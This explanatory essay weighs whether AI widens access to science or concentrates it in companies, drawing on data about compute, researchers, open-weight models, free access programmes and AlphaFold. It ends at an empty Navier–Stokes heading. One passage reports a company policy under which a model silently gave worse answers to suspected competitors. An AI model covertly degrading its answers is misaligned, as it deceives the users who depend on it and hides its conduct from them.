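# Will AI democratize science or concentrate it in compute-rich companies?

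## What is disputed, and how far companies lead AI research

Scientists now use artificial intelligence (AI) to write code, search the literature, analyse data and, in some fields, make discoveries. Some people argue that this opens science to more people, because researchers without a large laboratory or a rich university can get help that used to require both. Others argue that it concentrates science, because the most capable systems need data centres that only a few companies can afford, and those companies can then decide what to study and who sees the results.

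The two sides often mean different things by "access." Access has four levels, each requiring more money and skill than the one before.

- Reading a result. In 2017 researchers at Google published "Attention Is All You Need", the paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Anyone can read it and use the idea.
- Using a model. A chemist can put a question to ChatGPT and get an answer from OpenAI's machines. She cannot look inside the model, and OpenAI can change it, reprice it or withdraw it.
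- Running and modifying a model. Google released the language model BERT in 2018 for anyone to download. A research group can run it on its own computers and retrain it on, say, medical notes.
- Building a new model. An academically led team trained ProtT5-XXL, a model of protein sequences, from scratch on supercomputers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States.

If everybody reached the second level but only a few companies reached the fourth, AI would look democratic to people who want to use a model but concentrated to those who want to decide what the next one can do.

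A model consists largely of parameters, numbers that a training program adjusts repeatedly until the model predicts its training data well. Training takes computing power, or compute, which comes mostly from specialised chips in data centres, above all graphics processing units (GPUs). According to *Data on AI Models*, a database from the research organisation Epoch AI, which tracks the field, training compute for notable models has grown by a factor of 4.4 a year since 2010, which compounds to more than two-millionfold in a decade. Most of the growth came from developers spending more money, and a smaller part came from better hardware.

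A foundation model is a large pretrained model that people can adapt to many tasks, and a frontier model is one of the most capable general models at a given time. The developer of either can sell access through an API, a connection that lets a customer's software send questions and receive answers. It can publish the parameters, which makes the model open-weight and gives outsiders the third level of access, though the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones. If it also publishes the training data, the code and the intermediate versions, the model is fully open. A model that the developer keeps for its own staff is an internal model.

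### The case that companies lead

Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson set out the concentration case in the journal *Science* in March 2023. They argued that companies had come to dominate the three inputs of modern AI research (compute, data and skilled researchers) and that dominance of the outputs followed. MIT IDE's *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* summarises their argument.

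Companies get data as a by-product of serving customers. WhatsApp users alone sent roughly 100 billion messages a day in 2020. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson used the number of parameters as a rough proxy for compute and found that industry's image-classification models in 2021 were on average 29 times the size of academic ones. Academic demand for GPUs on Canada's national research computing platform had grown 25-fold since 2013, but supply met only a fifth of it. Companies were also hiring AI faculty away from universities at eight times the 2006 rate.

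Companies' lead in AI research rests on their greater spending. In 2021, US civilian agencies allocated $1.5 billion to AI, while companies worldwide spent more than $340 billion. Comparing one government with every company in the world overstates the gap, but any fair comparison would still show one. In Europe, an official estimate put the private share of AI investment at 67%.

The outputs moved the same way.

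| Measure in the 2023 *Science* article | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| New AI PhDs from North American universities who went to industry | 21% (2004) | almost 70% (2020) |
| Papers at leading AI conferences with an industry co-author | 22% (2000) | 38% (2020) |
| Industry's share of the largest AI models | 11% (2010) | 96% (2021) |
| Share of the time that industry, alone or with universities, held the record on 20 benchmarks | 62% (before 2017) | 91% (since 2020) |

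The rows on papers and benchmarks count work that companies shared with universities as industry work, so they measure company involvement more than company control. Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024), in *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*, counted joint work separately and found a similar pattern. Among the quarter of 650 notable models that used the most compute for their time, the share built by academic laboratories fell from around 65% in the early 2010s to about 10% in the early 2020s, and by 2022 teams from industry alone were building 81%. ProtT5-XXL, the largest academically led model of its type that they could find, used less than 1% of the compute of industry's largest.

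Industry's share is even larger in more recent figures. Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) publishes a yearly statistical survey of the field, which draws its model counts from Epoch's database. HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) attributed nearly 90% of 2024's notable models to industry, up from 60% in 2023. HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counted 95 notable models in 2025, of which 87 came from industry, five from collaborations between industry and universities, and one from academia alone. Of the 95, OpenAI released 19, Google 12 and the Chinese company Alibaba 11.

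Our World in Data's *Affiliation of research teams building notable AI systems, by year of publication* reproduces Epoch's criteria for a "notable" model. A model qualifies if it improved on the state of the art, drew many citations, had over a million monthly users, had historical significance, or cost over a million dollars to train. University models rarely have a million users or a million-dollar training bill, so two of the five criteria favour companies. The count is therefore a good measure of who builds big and popular systems, but not of who has ideas.

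Universities still publish far more AI papers than companies do. Stanford HAI counts 68% of AI publications in 2024 as academic and 11.5% as industrial. Industry's contribution to each year's 100 most-cited AI papers fell from 19 in 2022 to six in 2024, although those six must exclude joint work, since Google alone contributed to seven. Maganur and Kejriwal (2026), in *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration*, sorted 44,832 AI preprints from 2025 by the authors' employers and found 18,335 purely academic, 2,594 purely industrial and 7,441 mixed. They could not classify the remaining 16,462 automatically, but 62% of the 50 they checked by hand were academic. In every major subfield, the number of mixed papers was well below what it would be if authors teamed up at random.

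Companies build the models and universities write most of the papers, which seem to be largely about models that somebody else built. Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, examined some 6,500 papers on foundation models from eight leading conferences between 2022 and 2024. Academics were senior authors on 4,851 and industry researchers on 1,425. The median paper used four GPUs, and the most used models were Meta's open-weight Llama family. Only 13% of the papers concerned pretraining, the expensive first stage of building a model, and industry dominated the work that used the most compute. The GPU figure is uncertain, because only about one paper in six stated how many it used, and when the team surveyed authors, 46% of those it could check had used more than their papers reported. Even so, four GPUs is far fewer than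 a corporate data centre has. Academic AI research happens mostly at the third level of access, and the fourth belongs to companies, with few exceptions.

### Where the researchers went

The best evidence on people comes from *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, a US National Bureau of Economic Research working paper by Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026). Earlier studies mostly tracked researchers through their publications, but people who join companies publish less and drop out of view. Akcigit and colleagues matched academic authors to confidential US Census records of jobs and earnings, so they could follow the careers of 42,000 AI researchers from 2001 to 2021, whether or not those people kept publishing. They count people as AI researchers if they have published more in AI or an adjacent topic than in any other field. "Industry" means any main job outside higher education, so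 it includes hospitals as well as companies such as Google.

In 2001, 48% of these researchers worked in industry, and by 2019 68% did. Over the same period, the threshold for the best-paid 1% rose from $595,000 to $1.94 million a year in industry, and from $301,000 to $392,000 in academia, in 2015 dollars. The gap between the two grew about fivefold, to roughly $1.5 million a year, while the same gap among scientists of all fields grew by 75%. The true gap in AI is probably larger, because the records miss unexercised stock options and capital gains. Companies kept bidding for researchers after the data end. *How Sky-High AI Pay Warps Science* (Schneier, 2026) mentions a package of $250 million over four years that Meta reportedly offered to a single researcher.

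The average AI academic, by contrast, earned 22% less in real terms in 2021 than in 2001. Part of that drop came from the sample including more doctoral students and adjunct teachers as the field grew.

Academic AI researchers move to industry less often than talk of an exodus suggests. About 1.4% moved in 2001, 2.2% in 2010 and 3.4% in 2021. Among researchers under 40, the 2021 rate was 6.6%, which adds up quickly over a career, and about 70% of those who left were still in industry five years later. After 2017, the year of the transformer paper, more of these younger researchers left for firms that had at least 1,000 employees and were at least 20 years old, while moves to smaller or newer firms stayed flat.

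Akcigit and colleagues compared researchers who left academia for industry with researchers who changed jobs within academia, matched by field, age and year, so both groups were willing to move. Three years later, those who went to industry were publishing 64% fewer papers a year than the comparison group and obtaining 530% more patents. The percentage rise in patents is large because few academics patent at all; the chance of patenting in a given year rose by only six percentage points. The fall in papers is the larger change for science. Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026), in *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, reached a similar result using data on 150,000 computer scientists between 2005 and 2020. They compared authors whose papers a leading AI conference accepted with similar authors whose papers it rejected. Acceptance raised the chance of moving to a top technology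 firm within one to three years by two to six percentage points. Miserocchi and colleagues estimate that such moves result in about 1,000 fewer public AI papers a year and 2,000 fewer in other areas of computer science.

Newer evidence points the other way, at least for people at the start of their careers. In its chapter on education, Stanford HAI reports that 65% of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada went into industry in 2024, down from 77% in 2022, and argues that this challenges the story of a brain drain. Industry's share fell because universities took more new PhDs, up from 79 to 145, while the number going into industry barely changed, from 280 to 288. These figures are weak evidence about the senior people whom companies poach, and no data set as good as the Census one yet covers that group after 2021.

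### Why critics think it matters, and the reply

A company that employs the researchers and owns the machines also chooses which questions they study. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson compared the danger to the drug industry, where companies neglect the diseases of poorer countries because those countries cannot pay. They did not expect the usual division of labour, with universities doing basic research and firms applying it, because AI research is often both basic and applied. Whoever leads the applied work therefore also steers the basic work. The transformer, for example, was a basic advance that went into products almost at once.

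The direct evidence for steering is only suggestive. Besiroglu and colleagues studied 25 subfields of machine learning between 2012 and 2021 and found that a 10% rise in compute-related terms in papers went with a 1.7% fall in the share of papers by purely academic teams, and a 2.8% fall in language modelling. This fits the idea that companies take over questions that are expensive to study, but it does not show that universities would have asked different ones. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points to AI safety, where corporate research concentrates on work done before a product's release, such as testing and alignment (getting a model to behave as its developers intend), and gives less attention to problems that appear in use, such as bias.

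A second complaint is that outsiders cannot check the work. The evidence for this is much firmer, because it comes from counting what companies publish. Stanford HAI found that 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 were released without their training code, while four had fully open code. API access was the most common form of release, used for 45 models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, training data size or training length for several of their largest systems.

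Outsiders can still learn a good deal at the second level of access. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini, an academic, and Timnit Gebru, then at Microsoft, documented racial and gender bias in commercial face-recognition systems. But a critic who can only query a model can show that it fails, not why it fails or whether a different training set would have prevented the failure. A small university model can't always substitute for a company's large one, because some abilities and faults appear only in large models.

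The third worry is that the academics who remain will go easy on companies that pay for their research. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch, Ruas and two colleagues, 2025) examines the funding acknowledgements of 49,811 papers from ten AI conferences. The share with industry funding rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. These are minimum figures because not every author declares every source. Between 2018 and 2022, 12% of industry-funded papers met the study's threshold for being highly cited, compared with 4% of papers with public or non-profit funding and 2% of papers with no declared funding. Industry-funded papers also tended to cite one another. The study also repeats an earlier, more pointed finding that 59% of papers in top journals on the ethics and social effects of AI had at least one author with financial ties to large technology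 companies.

None of that shows that researchers softened their criticism, but critics describe how industry funding can shape research even if no one does. According to *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025), researchers with industry support have produced work that suits industry across many sectors. Reviews by scientists with soft-drink funding were much more likely to find no clear link between sugar and obesity. The scientists need not be dishonest, because a company can fund people whose honest interests already suit it. The money then helps them publish, win promotion and influence their field. An example from technology research is the study of how users might label false posts, which is real and useful but also encourages the idea that users are responsible for solving misinformation.

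But most of the hard evidence for this effect comes from food and medicine. *Corporate sponsorship of computer science conferences* (2026) notes that earlier studies of the harm from conference sponsorship deal mainly with medicine and public health. Governments also fund more academic AI research than companies do. Among the foundation-model papers whose funders Hao and colleagues could identify, 85% had government funding and 29% had corporate funding, and some had both. The evidence from sugar and drug research is a reasonable ground for suspecting the same bias in AI, but nobody has yet shown it to the same standard of proof.

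One reply to all three complaints is that companies did things universities could not. As late as 2012, a university team could still lead the field. AlexNet, the image-recognition system that started the deep learning boom, came from Geoffrey Hinton's group at the University of Toronto. A year later, Hinton and his two co-developers had moved to Google. Later models needed large clusters of chips and full-time engineers to keep them working, whereas doctoral research, as Besiroglu and colleagues point out, is usually done by one person or a small team. On this account, universities would not have built frontier models if companies hadn't, and such models would have arrived much later or not at all.

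Companies have also given researchers widely used software and models. Meta and Google developed PyTorch and TensorFlow, the software most academics use to write their models. After Google released BERT, the number of papers studying it at NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, rose from 20 in 2019 to 65 in 2021. Critics respond that companies release models when doing so benefits them, for example by getting them free testing or making their own tools the standard, and can stop when it no longer does.

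The reply is a good answer to the charge that companies crowded universities out of building large models, but it is weaker on whether outsiders can check those models. The cost of training explains why a company must build the model, but not why it must keep the training details secret. Competition and security may explain the secrecy, but those are different arguments. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson wanted enough public capacity to audit companies' models or build alternatives, through schemes such as the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which gives US researchers access to computing, data and models. They did not ask for universities to regain any particular share of AI research.

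All of these numbers describe people who make or study AI. They leave out scientists who only use it, such as a structural biologist who runs a downloaded model on her own proteins or a physicist who pays for a chatbot to check his algebra. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* argues that other sciences are also coming to depend on AI and the private sector, but its evidence of a shift in topics comes from AI safety, which is closely related to AI research. Even if companies built nearly every model, biology could still become accessible to more people, provided that biologists everywhere could run those models, though it could also become more concentrated if companies kept the best ones for their own biologists.

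## The case that open models and free access widen science

A scientist who wants a strong AI model without building one can download an open-weight model or use a company's product. Optimists think both options widen science. An open-weight model gives her the third level of access and lets her keep the same version throughout her study. A company's product usually gives her a more capable model, but only the second level of access.

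### Where open models come from

Open language models of this size began with volunteers. In 2020 OpenAI offered GPT-3, then the most capable language model, only through an API. EleutherAI, a group of programmers who met on the chat service Discord, set out to reproduce it. They published the Pile, an 825-gigabyte collection of training text, and by early 2022 had released a model with 20 billion parameters. BLOOM followed that July. More than a thousand researchers in BigScience, a project coordinated by the company Hugging Face, trained it on a French public supercomputer with a computing grant worth about €3 million. It had 176 billion parameters, about as many as GPT-3, and covered 46 human languages, including Yoruba and Swahili. Both groups reached the fourth level of access without a large technology company in charge.

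The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit in Seattle, continues that work with its fully open OLMo models. In 2025 the US National Science Foundation (NSF) committed $75 million and the chip company NVIDIA committed $77 million to a project in which Ai2 trains open models on scientific data and literature. The project's computers came online in May 2026, according to Ai2's *Open by design* (2026).

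Ai2 estimates that exploratory work can take up 82% of a training effort. Closed companies don't share those experiments, so other groups pay to repeat them. Publishing the training data also makes some studies possible. Yuan He, then at Oxford, and his colleagues studied whether a model is worse at recognising a fact when the names in it were rare in its training text. This required counting the names in that text, which they could do with OLMo because its training data is public.

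Ai2 has lost senior staff, though at least one member of the original OLMo team has returned. Nathan Lambert, who worked on OLMo's post-training (the later stages that turn a text predictor into a useful assistant), left in 2026. He conceded in Interconnects' *Farewell Ai2* that OLMo was far from the frontier even among models of its size, and that fully open post-training recipes were falling further behind. He still thought the work worthwhile, because graduate students can use a public recipe to study questions that Ai2 would never get to.

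Meta brought far more money to open models. When it released its largest Llama model in July 2024, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg argued that open AI would win as the free operating system Linux had, and would keep power from concentrating in a few companies. He also said Meta could afford to release its models because its business did not depend on selling access to them. But Meta's policy has changed more than once. In April 2026 it launched its Muse Spark model only through an API. *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI* (Chan, 2026) reports that in August Meta released Muse Glimmer, a small model for personal computers, and that Zuckerberg again warned against leaving advanced AI to a select few. In October Meta published the parameters of a much larger model, which its *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes as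 having 816 billion parameters and running on Apple's Mac Studio desktop computers.

Chinese open-weight models are the best evidence that strong models need not come from the richest companies. In January 2025 DeepSeek, a company that grew out of a hedge fund, released R1, an open-weight model that came close to OpenAI's best public reasoning model. DeepSeek estimated that the final training run of R1's base model cost under $6 million, excluding staff, earlier experiments and chip purchases. Other Chinese companies followed. By October 2026, *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (Lambert, 2026) counted more than 20 Chinese open-weight models that beat the best Western one, if the models just announced by Meta and the start-up Reflection are excluded.

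Lambert argued in *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (Interconnects, 2026) that many people want open models, but that the supply depends entirely on whether someone finds a business reason to release them. He expected Chinese developers to run short of funding first. Scientists can keep the models they have already downloaded, but developers have no obligation to release new ones.

### How open is an open model?

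David Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West made the best-known case against the optimists in *Nature* in 2024. They agreed that open models let outsiders inspect and adapt AI, but argued that this doesn't spread power, because anyone who wants to build or serve a large model still needs chips from NVIDIA, data and labour on a scale few can pay for, and usually a cloud platform owned by Amazon, Microsoft or Google. The AI Now Institute, a policy research group West helps to lead, has made the same argument about chips and cloud computing.

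Some open-model projects have relied on companies for chips or money. EleutherAI trained on chips that Google and the cloud company CoreWeave lent it, and NVIDIA is paying for half of Ai2's project. The largest open models are also hard to run. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, the leading open-weight model in December 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, they would not fit in the memory of a server with eight of NVIDIA's B300 chips. Most people who use such a model will rent it from a company that hosts it.

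But any host can rent out an open model, unlike a closed one, so hosts compete on price, and a laboratory unhappy with one host can take the same model to another. Most scientific work also does not need a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. The critics are right about who can build the next large model, but they have a weaker case against the claim that open models help a biologist who wants to adapt an existing one.

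People also dispute what counts as "open". The Open Source Initiative, which has long decided which software licences count as open source, published a definition of open-source AI in October 2024. To meet it, a developer must let anyone use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose, and must release the parameters and the code. The developer need not release the training data, but must describe it in enough detail for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

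Meta's Llama models failed this test, partly because their licence restricted some uses and required the largest companies to ask permission. Critics call it "open-washing" when a company takes credit for openness while withholding what matters. The open-source label also has legal value, because the European Union's AI Act requires less paperwork for some open-source models.

Other critics argued that the definition was too weak, because nobody can reproduce a model or find out what it learned from without the training data. The Open Source Initiative replied that a hospital can't publish its patients' records, and that a stricter rule would exclude every model trained on such data. Whether scientists need the original data depends on what they use the model for. A pathologist can retrain a model on her own slides without it, but a researcher needs it to test whether a model reasoned its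 way to an answer or had seen it before.

### How far open models trail

By most measurements, open models are three to eight months behind closed ones. If they were years behind, the third level of access would be worth little. Epoch AI combines many tests into one index and found an average lag of four months, or eight points, between January and May 2026. Eight points is about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of findings, includes narrower tests with longer lags. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested a single model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the lag by finding when a closed model had first reached the best open model's score.

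| Source and date | What was compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, with some unpublished tests | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
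| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, best open model (Chinese) | About 3 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, best US open model | About 6 months |

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. V4 Pro looked about two months behind on the tests DeepSeek chose to report, but it was eight months behind on CAISI's, which included some that no developer could have practised on. It solved 44% of the tasks in an unpublished software test, against 78% for GPT-5.5. The scores were much closer on FrontierScience, a set of hard science problems, at 74% and 79%. But developers can train for a known test, so the real gap in scientific work may be wider.

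Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) ran their own tests for *Are Open Models Catching Up?* and found that open models were catching up faster. Open models took about eight and a half months to match the first of OpenAI's reasoning models, and five to six months to match the first models that could reliably carry out long tasks on a computer. Moonshot's Kimi K3 outscored Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, but the researchers still preferred Fable for their daily work.

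All of these figures compare publicly available models. Companies also have internal models, so the gap between outside scientists and a company's own researchers is larger than any of these figures. A lag of a few months matters little to an ecologist classifying photographs, but it matters more in a race to solve a famous problem, where whoever is first gets the credit.

### Will money keep buying a lead?

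*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, by Hans Gundlach, Jayson Lynch and Neil Thompson, argues that industry's dominance may fade. Thompson also co-wrote the 2023 *Science* article on that dominance. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's research brief *AI* (2026) sets out the argument.

The argument starts from scaling laws, formulas that relate a model's loss (its error in predicting text) to the compute used to train it. In simplified form:

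L(C) = E + k × C^(−a)

Here L is the loss, C is the compute, E is the error that no model can remove, and k and a are constants. The exponent a is roughly 0.15, so each doubling of compute removes only about a tenth of the remaining removable error.

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson imagine two developers who each start by spending $1,000 on training. One multiplies its spending by 3.6 every year and the other stays at $1,000. Chips and algorithms improve for both. If algorithms double the value of a given amount of compute every eight months and chips double in power every two years, $1,000 buys four times as much effective compute each year. At these rates, the formula gives the rich developer a lead that grows for three to four years, to about 24% of the removable error both started with. The lead then shrinks because the rich developer has little error left to remove while the poor one is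 still improving quickly. After ten years it is about 11%, even though the rich developer is then spending about $366 million to the other's $1,000.

The first half of 2026 gave this argument some support. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, released in January, with about an eleventh of the compute OpenAI used for GPT-5, released the previous August, though Epoch calls its GPT-5 figure speculative. Kimi K2.5 scored 148 on Epoch's index and GPT-5 scored 150, a difference within the margin of error. Small models have improved quickly too. Epoch found in 2025 that models able to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best models from a year earlier or less, and an Ai2 model with 8 billion parameters now beats its 72-billion-parameter predecessor on key tests of image understanding. Lambert, who follows open models closely, was surprised that the closed companies' extra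 compute had not widened their lead.

Cheap models therefore reach an old frontier quickly. But the leaders still have an advantage, because the frontier keeps moving. The general lag was about three months in both late 2025 and December 2026, and when progress speeds up, the same lag means a larger difference in ability. The leading open developers are also not "meek" in the paper's sense, since a company that trains a model with trillions of parameters spends far more than $1,000.

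The argument assumes that better algorithms are common property, which looks doubtful in 2026 because the leading companies now keep many of theirs secret. Open developers recover some of what is hidden through distillation, training a model on a stronger model's answers. Zuckerberg defends the practice, while the Trump administration has promised to stop Chinese companies from using it on American models. Lambert thinks a crackdown would not decide the race.

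The formula also describes a model learning to predict a fixed body of text. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson were unsure whether it would hold for models that learn from synthetic or specially chosen data. Much recent progress comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and a training program rewards success. Companies with millions of customers can see which tasks matter and where their models fail, which is the main reason Lambert expects American closed models to pull ahead after all.

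### What scientists use

The best evidence on how much scientists use foundation models comes from *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier* (Trišović, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025). They listed 1,629 foundation models released by 2024 and found 522,248 papers that cited them. Because a paper can cite a model without using it, they had a language model read the sentences around 1.4 million citations and classify them as background mentions, use of a model without changes, or customisation, such as retraining it on new data. They then corrected for the classifier's mistakes. Counting citations alone would have overstated adoption by 160%.

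The share of papers that adopted an AI model, by using or customising it, rose from 0.06% in 2016 to 1.5% in 2024. It reached 38% in linguistics and 19% in computer science, though most of the 23 fields had passed only 1%. Since 2019, 78% of the models that scientists adopted have been open-weight. Scientists customised the model in 40% of adoptions of open models, compared with 18% for closed ones. This is strong evidence for the optimists, because scientists in many fields are using the third level of access and don't merely have it.

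Those scientists mostly used small, old models. In 2015 the average model they adopted was 5.4 times larger than the average model being built, but by 2024 the average model being built was 6.9 times larger than the average one they adopted. Nearly three-quarters of adopted models had under a billion parameters, and the typical model was at least three years old when the paper appeared. Trišović and colleagues suggest this is because large models cost too much and are too difficult to run.

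That is plausible, but some of the gap may be harmless. Vision models made up 62% of adoptions over the whole period, while language models, which tend to be much larger, made up 51% of the models being built. A microscopist who needs to outline cells in an image may not need a language model with hundreds of billions of parameters.

Since 2020, papers that used models with ten times as many parameters have, on average, received 1.2 times as many citations and appeared in journals whose impact factor (roughly, the average number of citations to a journal's recent papers) was 0.9 higher. These are correlations. Trišović and colleagues adjusted for year and field, but rich, well-known laboratories can afford larger models and would attract more citations anyway.

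Use of closed models grew by 423% a year between 2020 and 2023, against 24% for open ones, although from a much smaller base. The study probably misses much of this use, since a chemist who asks ChatGPT to fix her code seldom cites it. OpenAI's *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* reports that about 1.3 million people use ChatGPT for advanced science and mathematics each week. The open share among all the models scientists use today could therefore be well below 78%.

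### Free access to closed models

OpenAI started in 2015 as a non-profit that promised to encourage its researchers to publish. In 2019 it held back the full version of GPT-2 for nine months because it feared misuse. It published a detailed paper on GPT-3 but did not release the model's weights, and in 2023 it declined to disclose GPT-4's size, training data or hardware, citing both safety and competition. It has since released some open-weight models, including gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, but not its best ones.

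One current answer to the charge that AI concentrates science is to offer the best models free as a service. In July 2026 OpenAI offered free access to 100,000 academic researchers through 2027, starting with 10,000 that summer. Each gets a year of roughly what a $200-a-month subscription provides, according to Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access*, and can invite four colleagues, who count towards the total. OpenAI says it would rather equip the people who know the scientific problems than choose which ones deserve attention. The offer is useful to a mathematician or biologist without a large grant, who needs no engineers or chips to use it.

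The offer is less democratic than its size suggests. OpenAI said the benefits of frontier AI should not be concentrated in well-resourced laboratories, but it limited the programme to selected universities with high research activity. The first places went to institutions such as the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton and the École normale supérieure in Paris. A teacher at a small college, who might gain most, cannot apply. Axios also pointed out that researchers who study AI itself mainly want parameters and training data, which the programme does not provide. OpenAI and Anthropic say restricting access to the parameters helps prevent misuse.

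A company can also change the service without telling the people who depend on it. *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* recounts how Anthropic adopted a policy that let its model silently give worse answers to people who seemed to be training a competing system. Anthropic dropped the policy after researchers protested. The policy would not have affected scientists running a downloaded model.

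Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the most ambitious case for what closed models could do in his October 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace". He predicted that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten. He reasoned that a few discoveries, such as the gene-editing tool CRISPR, drive much of the progress, and that a small number of very able people make a surprising share of them. He argued that millions of copies of an AI as able as those people might raise the rate of such discoveries tenfold, even though experiments and clinical trials would still take time.

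If Amodei is right, patients everywhere and scientists who read the results could benefit enormously. But he pictured the AI as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", and whoever owns the data centre can decide what the geniuses work on and what to publish. Companies have already begun to work this way. Google DeepMind has used AlphaFold to study protein structures, and OpenAI has worked on open problems in mathematics. Amodei was less confident that AI would reduce inequality than that it would make discoveries.

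## What companies do with their discoveries: proteins and mathematics

AI companies have made major discoveries in protein biology and mathematics, but have shared them very differently. Biologists could download DeepMind's best protein model within a year of its first big success, and academics have since built models about as good. Mathematicians can read the proofs that OpenAI's strongest model found, but they could not use the model when the proofs came out.

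### AlphaFold

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Working out one shape in a laboratory can take months or years. In 2020 DeepMind, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, entered its AlphaFold 2 model in CASP, a contest to predict shapes that laboratories have measured but not yet published. AlphaFold 2's typical error in placing a protein's backbone was about one ångström, which is less than the width of a carbon atom. The next best team's typical error was 2.8 ångströms.

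In July 2021 DeepMind described AlphaFold in *Nature* and released its parameters and the code for running it, but not the code for training it. A week later it opened a free database with the European Bioinformatics Institute. The database began with about 350,000 predicted structures and grew within a year to over 200 million, covering nearly every known protein. Most biologists therefore never needed to run AlphaFold, because they could look up its predictions. For those who did, DeepMind barred commercial use of the parameters until January 2022.

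Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind and shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold 2, has presented the system as a gift to science. That description is fair, since more than two million people in 190 countries had used it by the time of the prize.

DeepMind shared much less of AlphaFold 3, which predicts how proteins fit with other molecules, including DNA and drugs. It developed the model with Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company that Hassabis founded and Alphabet also owns. *Nature* published the paper in May 2024 without the code, although its policy normally requires authors to provide it. Scientists got pseudocode, which outlines the program's steps but can't be run, and a free website. The site allowed ten predictions a day, barred commercial use and accepted only a short list of drug-like molecules.

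More than a thousand scientists signed a letter of protest. They argued that nobody could test or build on the paper's claims without the code, and said that one reviewer had repeatedly asked for it and never received it. *Nature*'s editors replied that private companies fund most of the world's research and publish little of it, so a journal that wants to see their work sometimes has to make exceptions. They also mentioned biosecurity. DeepMind said it had to balance scientists' access against Isomorphic's ability to develop drugs.

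In November 2024 DeepMind released AlphaFold 3's code for non-commercial use and offered the parameters to academics who applied for them. Academics had waited six months for this third level of access, which lets them run and modify the model, and small biotechnology companies still don't have it. DeepMind's terms also forbid anyone to train a similar model on AlphaFold 3's predictions.

### How academics copied it

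David Baker's group at the University of Washington began work on RoseTTAFold after DeepMind presented AlphaFold 2 at the contest, and published it in the same week as DeepMind's paper. RoseTTAFold was less accurate than AlphaFold 2, and the group thought its limited hardware might explain part of the gap. It still beat every other system from the 2020 contest, and it could predict a smaller protein's structure in about ten minutes on a gaming graphics card.

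OpenFold's developers, led by Mohammed AlQuraishi's laboratory at Columbia University, trained a copy of AlphaFold 2 from scratch and matched its accuracy. In 2022 they released the training code and data that DeepMind had not. Training took roughly 50,000 GPU-hours, or about $100,000 at a rental price of $2 an hour. Within weeks of AlphaFold 3's code becoming available, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) released Boltz-1. They reported accuracy on a par with AlphaFold 3 from about a quarter of the computing time, and they let anyone use the model, including companies.

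Copying AlphaFold was possible because the expensive part, the data, was already public. DeepMind trained AlphaFold on the Protein Data Bank, a free archive to which laboratories have contributed measured structures since 1971, mostly at taxpayers' expense. Training AlphaFold 2 took about 11 days on hardware that DeepMind compared to 100 to 200 GPUs, which is little compute by the standards of language models. DeepMind had also explained its method in detail. A university could therefore build a new model, the fourth level of access, for less than the cost of many laboratory instruments.

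That may not last, because drug companies hold many structures they have never published, and a model trained on them would be much harder to copy. In February 2026 Isomorphic reported that its new drug-design system was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on a hard test of predicting how drugs bind to proteins. It published the scores but not the method. By then, some of AlphaFold's developers had gone into the drug business. Simon Kohl, for example, who helped build AlphaFold 2, left to found Latent Labs, which sells access to models that design new proteins.

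### Biosecurity

Some scientists would restrict access to biological models because a model that helps design a useful protein or virus might also help someone design a harmful one, and a developer can't recall a model that people have downloaded. Some open projects instead leave risky data out of training. The Arc Institute, a non-profit in California, released its DNA model Evo 2 in full but excluded viruses that infect people, animals and plants from the training data.

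Critics reply that a skilled user can add the missing data later, and that the same gaps hinder vaccine researchers. Many of them would rather control the step from computer to laboratory. In 2024 more than a hundred protein designers, including Baker, pledged to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders for dangerous sequences.

The case for restriction is stronger for models that design new viruses than for models that predict the shapes of proteins. It does little to justify how DeepMind handled AlphaFold 3, since the remaining limits are mainly on commercial use.

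### The Navier–Stokes problem

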